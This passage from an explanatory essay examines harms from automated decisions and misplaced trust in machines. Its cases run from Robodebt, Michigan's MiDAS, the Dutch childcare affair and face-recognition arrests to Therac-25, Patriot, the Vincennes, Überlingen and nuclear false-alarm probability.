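She actually owes nothing. The tax office had her annual income right and the computer divided it correctly, so testing the software for bugs would not have revealed the problem. Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but the income of someone who needs benefits for half the year probably varies.

Before the department treated a discrepancy as a debt, it required the person to explain it. If she didn't provide enough information, the department decided that she owed the money and could take it from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account. The woman in the example would have needed proof of when she earned her wages, such as old payslips, to refute a claim that rested only on her annual total.

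The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,070 each. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. For some of these people, the department later recalculated the debt without averaging and found that they owed at least as much as it had taken.

### Who could have stopped Robodebt

The best chance to stop Robodebt came before it started. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging income might be inconsistent with the law, which required the department to look at actual fortnightly income. Policy staff pointed out that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015, a document sent to two ministers still included that department's advice that the law would need to change. But by early March, the proposal for Cabinet said no new law was necessary. It didn't mention averaging,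 and it falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

This account comes from the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, and the Federal Court quotes it at length. Cabinet members could have asked for legal advice, but the proposal gave them no reason to. The government also expected the package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

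The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against benefit decisions, then rejected averaging in numerous cases. A ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept using averaging against everyone else. According to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme also continued despite heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. In November 2019, the month a class action began, the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone.

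Excessive trust in computers explains little of this. The lawyers and tribunal members saw what was wrong without examining any software, and senior officials had received their advice. Trust may have mattered more among the people who received the letters. Some presumably paid because they assumed the government's figure was right. Others paid because they had no payslips, and in some cases the department took the money itself.

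### The Robodebt findings and compensation

The royal commission concluded in its July 2023 report that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The report found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, according to a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024). The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

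The government had already reduced the debts to zero in 2020, and in 2021 a court approved a settlement of about A$112 million. The commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled. The lawyers used them to allege that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to a second settlement before any trial, so no court has decided whether particular officials knew.

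The Federal Court approved that settlement in June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation, and about 125,000 people have registered for a share (AAP, 2026). AAP puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. People who repaid money on a debt based wholly on averaging can take a fixed A$1,750 without submitting evidence. They can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may pay much more, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Individual payments should begin in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme started, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

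### Fraud findings without a reply

Michigan's unemployment agency also used averaged wages, but it accused people of fraud as well as claiming money from them. It introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* sets out the steps.

When a claimant's records did not match what an employer had paid, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post, and if she missed the deadline, the rules required a finding that she had knowingly misled the agency. If she did answer, some of the multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud even if she also said that she had not lied on purpose. Fraud requires intent, but the program could not determine whether a claimant had intended to mislead anyone.

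Some of the mismatches were false. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended spreading a person's earnings over a period if the employer didn't respond and the claimant had no credible figures. If someone lost her job halfway through a three-month quarter and the agency spread her wages over the whole quarter, she would appear to have kept working while she claimed benefits.

In another opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the agency sent questionnaires without telling claimants why it suspected them or warning them that failing to reply would count as fraud. MiDAS checked claims from the previous six years, so it sent many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using. It never sent some questionnaires.

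After a fraud finding, the system issued the claimant two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, along with a bill. She had 30 days to appeal. The notices left out her right to appeal later if she had a good reason, and many people learned of the finding only after the 30 days had passed. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, and if she did not pay, the agency took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

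The agency billed Patti Jo Cahoo for a $7,095 overpayment and a $28,380 penalty. She had chosen to receive messages online, and admitted that she deleted the agency's emails and didn't read its letters because she was no longer claiming benefits. Kristen Mendyk's questionnaire and notices went to her old address after she moved. The agency's records show that the system completed the last stages of her case within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., but an agency witness maintained that an examiner had made the decision.

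Mendyk accepted that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. While bankrupt, she signed an agreement in which she admitted fraud and which reduced a claim of more than $32,000 to less than $7,000. As with the sub-postmasters' guilty pleas, even someone who had made an honest mistake would have had good reason to sign.

### How many Michigan findings survived review

The agency eventually reviewed the cases in which people had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

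| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

News reports often give a higher error rate of 93%, as in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That figure comes from a first review of 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). The later review covered more cases, so 85% is the better estimate for findings made by computer alone. It upheld only 15% of those findings, about the same as the share of correct flags in the earlier bank fraud example.

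The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. Other reversals were due to averaging, which accounted for 72% of those in one batch of the cases with staff involvement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often failed to do. Some of those people may have been working while they claimed benefits, but the agency had accused them of fraud without evidence of when they worked.

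The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator may mean that the human check helped, or that the agency referred stronger cases. Either way, a 44% reversal rate is very high for findings that a person could have rejected. One likely reason is that staff applied the same decision rules as the computer. An investigator who followed those rules would also have found fraud whenever a claimant didn't reply, so her agreement added no new evidence.

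The agency could also infer little from people's failure to appeal. Only 4,955 fraud cases from this period, about 7% of the total, had gone through appeals, and the review reversed 70% of the rest. The state's Auditor General found that only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal, as Michigan Public reported. In 2019 the state was still looking for about 500 people it owed refunds, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

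### Who could have stopped MiDAS

Several people could have prevented the false findings when the agency designed the system. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former head of the agency, testified that he had recommended against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". (He was a defendant, and it isn't clear which director he told.) CSG had suggested telling claimants clearly that they had to reply and having an examiner review the system's recommendations, though an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. But CSG also wanted the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud, and the agency chose a design that could reach a finding without staff.

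Once the system was running, the staff who heard from claimants had little power to help. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* describes the evidence of Debra Singleton, who ran the department that collected overpayments. She could not stop a collection. If a caller questioned the fraud finding itself, her staff told the caller to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy did not allow transfers.

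The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, had the automatic fraud findings switched off in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. By then it had been running for 22 months.

The state dropped criminal charges against 186 people and announced $20.8 million in refunds, the Associated Press reported. A court gave final approval to a separate $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). But Cahoo, Mendyk and two others lost their claim against Geskey and Moffet-Massey on appeal. The judges said in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw) that the state had sent the four notices and offered them appeals before they lost any money, and that no clearly established law made this procedure inadequate. They did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

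### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

An algorithm was only part of the Dutch childcare benefits affair, although people often describe it as a case of an algorithm falsely accusing parents of fraud. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose benefit applications for closer checks. The model's factors included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which made foreigners more likely to be selected, but an official had to examine the file and decide what to do.

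The size of the debts came from the law and how the authority applied it, not from a model. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If a mother received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid the last €300 of her own share, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency the parents used. An internal legal adviser warned in 2017 that the authority had treated one such group wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

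Officials who reviewed the files selected by the model could have cleared the parents, but they usually did not know why the model had selected a file. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, could have limited repayment to the amount in doubt, but it held for years that the law left it no choice. It changed its interpretation only in October 2019. The affair harmed tens of thousands of families, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021.

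### False matches in a large database

Police face recognition has a different weakness, which comes from the number of comparisons. To identify a suspect, the software compares an image, often a still from a security camera, with every photograph in a database. Suppose it wrongly matches two different people only once in a million comparisons, and the database holds 10 million photographs:

expected false matches = 10,000,000 × (1 / 1,000,000) = 10

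The search gives police about ten wrong candidates, plus the culprit if he is in the database and the software finds him. If he isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong. The same error rate would be excellent for unlocking a phone, which requires only one comparison. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also contains more people who look like him.

Many police facial recognition systems return a ranked list of the most similar faces, so there is a top candidate even when the right person is not in the database. Security footage is often dark or blurred, which makes mistakes more likely. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers used it alone.

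### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole five watches, worth about $3,800, from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police used face recognition software to search a database for a match to a still from the shop's security video, and it returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. They warned in their report that the result was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.

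Detroit police then put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor for the shop. She had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams, and the police used her choice to get a warrant.

In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his house in front of his wife and two young daughters. The police held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the image of the thief, he held it next to his face and said it wasn't him. One detective said the computer must have got it wrong, but the police did not release him until that evening. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and in 2024 Detroit paid him $300,000.

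The line-up mostly repeated the software's match, though it looked like a second piece of evidence. The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor was then asked, in effect, which of six faces looked most like the man in that same video. The other five had not come first in a search for lookalikes, so she was likely to choose Williams whether or not he was guilty. A witness who had seen the thief in person could have made the same mistake, but she might also have remembered something the camera missed.

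The detective handling the case could have caught the error before the line-up by checking where Williams was at the time of the theft. Williams had posted a video of himself driving home from work at about that time. The detective seems to have treated the line-up as the check that the report called for, and everyone who acted after that could cite a witness.

### How many wrongful arrests are known

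In January 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that police in the United States had wrongfully arrested at least eight people after a face recognition match. Most of them were Black. The newspaper also found that 15 police departments had arrested people identified by the software without independent evidence linking them to the crime.

In another case, in April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a search returned his photograph and the victim picked him from a line-up. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and phone records placed him miles from the crime. The police held him for more than two days.

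The true total is probably higher, because police don't always tell defendants that they used face recognition. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the known cases, because there is no reliable national count of searches or the resulting arrests. Police credit the software with leads in serious crimes that they might not otherwise have solved.

Police sometimes make an arrest even when they can see evidence that a facial recognition match is wrong. In February 2023, Detroit police went to Porcha Woodruff's home with a warrant to arrest her for a carjacking. A facial recognition search had returned an old photograph of her, and the victim had picked it from a line-up. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. She pointed to her belly and asked the officers whether they were joking, but they had a warrant and arrested her. She spent about 11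 hours in custody.

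## Deaths from trusting a machine and from overruling one

The police could release Porcha Woodruff after 11 hours, but a radiation beam or a missile can kill before anyone has time to question the output behind it. The table compares four disasters in which people had both a machine's output and other evidence, although in one of them the other evidence was very thin. People relied on a wrong output in the first two cases and acted against a correct one in the last two, though the Vincennes case is more mixed.

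| Disaster | Machine's output | What people believed | Contrary evidence | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, 1985–1987 | Little or no radiation delivered | An overdose was impossible | Patients' pain and burns | 3 |
| Patriot missile batteries, Iraq, 2003 | Incoming missile | Incoming missile | Very little at the battery | 3 |
| USS Vincennes, Persian Gulf, 1988 | Aircraft climbing | Fighter descending to attack | The altitude on the crew's own consoles | 290 |
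| Mid-air collision at Überlingen, 2002 | Instruction to climb | The controller's order to descend came first | The instruction to climb | 71 |

### The Therac-25 overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating tumours with radiation, and installed 11 in North America. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traced six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

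The first patient, a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat when the beam came on and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. About two weeks later the hospital's physicist noticed a red patch on her back that matched the one on her front, as though a burn had gone through her. He had asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it out, and AECL's engineers had told him it couldn't. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. She lost her breast and the use of her arm.

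The machine had two modes. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. X-ray mode needed a beam about 100 times stronger, because it had to pass through a metal target and a filter that absorbed much of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, it hit the patient at almost full strength.

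This happened twice at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, and then moved to the bottom of the screen.
2. The software began to set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. She noticed her mistake, went back up, changed the "x" to an "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom, all within those eight seconds.
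4. One part of the program registered the change and put the turntable in the electron position. Another part had stopped checking for changes too early, and left the beam set for X-rays.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two simultaneous processes finishes first. A slow typist would never have triggered it, but the operator at Tyler had become fast with practice.

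The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 the operator had requested. The reading was low because the strong beam had overwhelmed the dose sensors. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did when the machine paused, and it fired again while the patient was trying to get up. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. His prescription was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times as much, in less than a second on a spot about a centimetre across. He died five months later.

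The operator had good reason to think the message was harmless. The manual didn't explain it, and an AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose had been either too high or too low. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. If a machine pauses 20 times a day for 250 days a year, and one of those 5,000 pauses follows an overdose, an operator who always presses "P" will be right 4,999 times. The operator at Tyler therefore doubted the machine's error message but believed the low dose it displayed. She had also learned in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

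### How AECL explained away the burns

AECL had little basis for its confidence. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and gave no reason for its estimate that the computer had a one in 100 billion chance of selecting the wrong energy. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It then redesigned the switch mechanism and claimed the machine was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

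That figure influenced the next hospital. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff considered the slots in the machine's blocking trays as a cause, ruled out chemotherapy, and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL sent them two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused the burn, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not suspected an overdose because of the claimed improvement in safety. Like the sub-postmasters who heard that nobody else had trouble with Horizon, the hospital did not know about the other cases.

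AECL also told the Tyler hospital that it knew of no overdoses. Its engineers tested the machine for a day, failed to reproduce the malfunction and suggested that the first patient might have received an electric shock. An independent firm found no electrical fault, so the hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same quick correction, and the beam hit a second patient in the face. He died three weeks later.

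The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough. AECL's engineer said he couldn't reproduce the error, and succeeded only after Hager told him to hurry.

### The missing interlock

An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same programming error but did not injure anyone, because protective circuits that worked independently of the software, called hardware interlocks, stopped the beam. At the University of Chicago, the Therac-20's fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it, then stopped tripping for months. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist at the university found that the students were setting off the error by editing the screen in unusual ways.

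This comparison is close to a controlled experiment because the same coding error blew a fuse in one machine and killed two people in the other. AECL had decided not to duplicate all the existing hardware protections in the Therac-25, reasoning that the computer could do the checking.

Correcting the error was not enough either, because a different one caused another overdose at Yakima in January 1987. During setup, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable unless the counter was at zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator who pressed the "set" button at that moment could turn on the beam with the turntable in the wrong place. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications related to the overdose.

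AECL eventually added hardware that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. An independent shut-off like this would have protected patients even if everyone had gone on trusting the software. Leveson and Turner caution against naming one cause for the accidents. Besides overconfidence, they list poor software engineering and the lack of any procedure for following up reports.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

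Patriot is an American system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter in separate incidents, killing three crew members, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the system had classified one fighter as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

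Patriot did its main job well. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas it was defending, and the board counted eight successful interceptions and one probable one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same period, more than 4,000 for every missile. Even a very low false alarm rate is dangerous at that ratio:

false alarm rate at which half of all alarms are wrong = 9 / 41,000 ≈ 0.02%

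If the system had misidentified one flight in about 4,600 as a missile, it would have reported as many false missiles as real ones. Although it shot down only two aircraft in 41,000 missions, those two were 18% of the 11 targets it engaged, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

The crews had little evidence against the classification. A battery can send an aircraft a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. The board found that this identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. If friendly aircraft often fail to reply, a missing reply is only weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Other radars might have tracked the aircraft correctly, but the links between systems were so limited that a battery could be "very much alone".

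Training had also prepared the crews to accept the output. Patriot has an automatic and a semi-automatic mode. A psychologist who began working with it in the late 1970s describes it in a 2017 report for the think tank CNAS as one of the first American weapons able to use lethal force with little direct human oversight. The board found that crews in Iraq used a largely automatic procedure and had learned to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, in which nearly everything on the screen would be hostile and people would be too slow to decide, but it was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

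Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Requiring a crew to approve each launch is a weak safeguard if the crew has lost those skills.

The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also wanted the Pentagon to fix the identification system and set up safe return routes for aircraft. It noted that the data were often too limited to establish the exact causes of the incidents, so nobody can say how much the crews' trust in the system contributed.

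### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus carrying 290 people took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, which was a civilian and military airfield. Seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes shot down the airliner with two missiles.

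The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the flight accurately. For the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what its consoles had shown. The tapes showed the Airbus climbing steadily to 13,500 feet at about 380 knots and transmitting a civilian identification code. But after the attack, the crew of the Vincennes reported that the aircraft had been descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots and transmitting a military code.

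The first mistake came from believing a machine. An operator sent a query to the aircraft's transponder with a device that picked up replies from one area at a time. He had to move that area by hand to follow the aircraft, but he seems to have left it on the airfield. The device showed a military code, probably from a fighter on the ground, that the crew associated with F-14s, and he announced an F-14. The main system never linked that code to the airliner.

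Once the crew believed this, other facts seemed to fit. The aircraft was heading for the ship and didn't answer radio warnings. The flight schedule didn't correct the mistake, because the airliner had left 27 minutes late. In the previous month, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft, of which only two were airliners, so going by experience, an aircraft worth challenging was probably military. But so few were airliners because crews recognised most airliners without having to challenge them. More than 1,700 commercial flights a week passed through the nearby Oman control centre.

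The second mistake was the report that the airliner was descending. A petty officer began announcing this over the ship's internal circuit as the aircraft came within about 15 miles. The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed it on without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown a climb. He later said he had reacted to people he had worked with and knew to be reliable. The captain, William Rogers, was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not display altitude. He decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, when he had known of the aircraft for less than four minutes.

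Investigators never fully explained that report. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress misreads information to fit what he already expects. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), by the director of the Navy's history command, gives a different explanation. According to Cox, the computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to an American jet that was descending far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got a correct answer about the American jet instead of the airliner.

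The ship's data support part of this. Track number 4474 belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew reported for the airliner. But that aircraft was at 11,900 feet at that moment, not 7,800, and the published timeline does not include the captain's question. Some of the crew may also have misremembered when they saw 7,800 feet, because the airliner climbed through that altitude a few minutes before the attack and fell through it afterwards.

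If Cox is right, the crew believed an accurate output but attached it to the wrong aircraft, because the system reused numbers within minutes. Even on the Navy's explanation, nobody considered the altitude reading and rejected it. An officer followed his colleagues instead of looking at the output, which was close to the reverse of automation bias.

Fogarty's team thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably hadn't determined the decision to fire, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked.

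David Carlson, who commanded another ship, the frigate USS Sides, saw that the aircraft was climbing and detected no sign of a fighter's radar. According to Cox, he correctly judged it to be an airliner but did not tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew a better picture than his own. The system did provide a better picture, but he had no way of knowing that the officers on the Vincennes weren't looking at it.

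Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to modify the displays and introduce psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe had suggested showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

### The collision at Überlingen

The pilots at Überlingen had a clearer choice, because a machine and a person gave them opposite instructions. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units exchange signals so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

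A controller in Zurich was handling two workstations while his colleague rested. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the conflict, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions, repeated his order. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided about half a minute later. All 71 people on board died, many of them children on a school holiday trip.

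The controller's order would probably have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. It became deadly because the Boeing's crew followed the instruction from their collision-avoidance system, TCAS. TCAS can keep two aircraft apart only if neither crew does the opposite of its instruction, so a pilot who overrules it also defeats the other pilot's attempt to escape.

The Tupolev's captain had reasons to follow the controller instead of TCAS. Germany's air accident investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. The captain also had reason to think the controller could see more than he could. But the controller had other traffic to deal with, his visual collision warning was switched off for maintenance, and colleagues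 in Karlsruhe who had seen the danger could not reach him by telephone.

The same conflict had nearly caused a much larger disaster over Japan 17 months earlier, when a Boeing 747 followed a controller's mistaken order to descend although TCAS had instructed it to climb. The other aircraft was also descending, as TCAS had instructed, and the two planes barely missed each other. International rules now explicitly require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise.

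### Matching the remedy to the error

Wrongly trusting a machine and wrongly overruling one can both kill people, but these four cases can't show which is more dangerous. The last two killed 361 people and the first two killed six, mainly because airliners carry more people than fighters or treatment tables. We also know about all four because they went wrong, so they leave out the collisions that TCAS prevented and the false alarms that operators rightly ignored.

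No single rule would have prevented the deaths in all four cases. Always following the machine would almost certainly have saved the people at Überlingen and might have saved those on Flight 655. It would not have helped the Patriot's victims, and at Tyler the machine's reading was false. Requiring a person to make the final decision would have changed nothing on the Vincennes, where a person already made it. Aegis left the crew to identify the type of aircraft they were tracking.

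The Vincennes case therefore suggests that giving Patriot crews more control, as the Defense Science Board proposed, may not be enough on its own. A person who can veto a launch also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the system's classification, a display that makes that evidence easy to see, and enough time to look at it. The board also proposed better identification and better links between radars, which would supply some of that evidence.

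When people have only seconds to act, an institution has to decide in advance whether they should follow the machine. Always following it suits TCAS, because the two aircraft's units coordinate with each other and a needless climb is usually harmless, but it would not suit Patriot, where a needless launch can kill a friendly crew. With the Therac-25, the patient had no time to react and the operator had no reliable reading, so the safest remedy was a circuit that worked regardless of what either believed.

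The crew of the Vincennes made both errors within seven minutes, so general advice to trust computers more, or to trust them less, would have been little use to them. More trust might have led the officer to check the altitude on his console, but it would also have strengthened the crew's belief in the F-14 signal. They needed to know that the altitude reading was reliable and that the military code might have come from a different aircraft.

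## What standard a lethal decision should require

Acting on a computer's output should require a stricter standard when an error could kill someone than when it could freeze a bank account. Death is irreversible, and the person most likely to know that the output is wrong can't dispute it afterward. There may be only minutes to look for other evidence, and the reported event may be so rare that most alarms are false. If thousands of decisions rely on one system, a single fault can kill many people before anyone notices.

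These are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that holding fire is always safer. If a Patriot crew ignores a real missile, the people the missile kills can't challenge the crew's decision either. A standard for lethal decisions has to account for both firing by mistake and failing to fire at a real threat.

### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability that an output is right, L1 the loss from acting on it wrongly, and L2 the loss from wrongly holding back. On average:

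loss from acting = (1 − p) × L1

loss from holding back = p × L2

Acting is better when (1 − p) × L1 is less than p × L2. Rearranging this gives the decision threshold, the probability of being right above which acting is better than not acting:

p > L1 / (L1 + L2)

Lethal decisions don't always require near certainty. If wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire are equally bad, the threshold for firing is a 50% chance that the target is a missile. But suppose that wrongly shooting down an aircraft would kill 2 crew members, and failing to stop a real missile would kill 18 soldiers. The threshold is then 2 / (2 + 18) = 10%, so a battery could be right to fire at something that is probably a friendly aircraft.

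Launching nuclear weapons in response to a warning should require near certainty that the attack is real. A launch against a country that hasn't attacked could start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. Waiting might cost the country many of its land-based missiles, but its submarines could still retaliate, and launching earlier would not save its cities. If a mistaken launch would do 10,000 times as much harm as waiting during a real attack, the probability that the attack is real should be at least 99.99% before the country launches.

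The formula does not determine how large the losses are. An army that counts a foreign civilian's death as a tenth as bad as the death of one of its own soldiers can lower its threshold without any new evidence. The formula also covers only two choices, when there is often a third, such as waiting or taking a precaution that is easy to reverse. Weak evidence can justify an easily reversed precaution, because little is lost if the alarm is false.

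### How often a missile warning is right

Suppose the probability of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. By Bayes' rule:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

The system would give a false alarm roughly every three years, while a real attack would come about once in 2,700 years. Only about one alarm in a thousand would therefore be correct, which is far below the threshold for a nuclear launch.

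A second system with the same error rates helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first system's. The probability of an attack rises to about 50% if both give an alarm on the same day, and falls to about one in 100,000 if only one does. The United States used satellites that detect a missile's heat and radars that track the missile itself, so that whatever caused an error in one would probably not cause an error in the other.

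The base rate matters just as much. If the daily probability of attack during a crisis were one in a thousand, a single alarm would be right about half the time, and two independent alarms would be right 99.9% of the time. But nobody can measure these probabilities, because no such attack has ever happened, so two careful officers could disagree about the same alarm.

Real alarms were more frequent than in this example. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, reported that American command posts held 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate possible threats to North America, and 69 more in the first half of 1980. Four alarms in those 547 days, or one every 137 days, led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior officials. One of the four came from a real launch of four Soviet missiles in a training exercise. If the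 probability of an attack were one in a million a day, about one threat assessment conference in 7,000 would concern a real attack.

### The American false warnings of 1979 and 1980

A radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine off the coast of Oregon, and at four in the morning on 3 October 1979 the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, an aide to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report it. Odom later said the call made him wonder how to use his "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

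Five weeks later, on 9 November, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live displays at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watched for missiles. The same false data reached the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. The press blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that test software had somehow transferred its data to the warning displays. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds.

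Officers found the error within minutes by checking the raw satellite data and the radars, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that they also had reason to doubt the warning from the start, because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm. In effect, they used both a second source and the base rate to judge the warning.

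The false warnings of June 1980 began with a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. Early on 3 June, SAC's display showed 2 missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch, but still sent bomber crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines.

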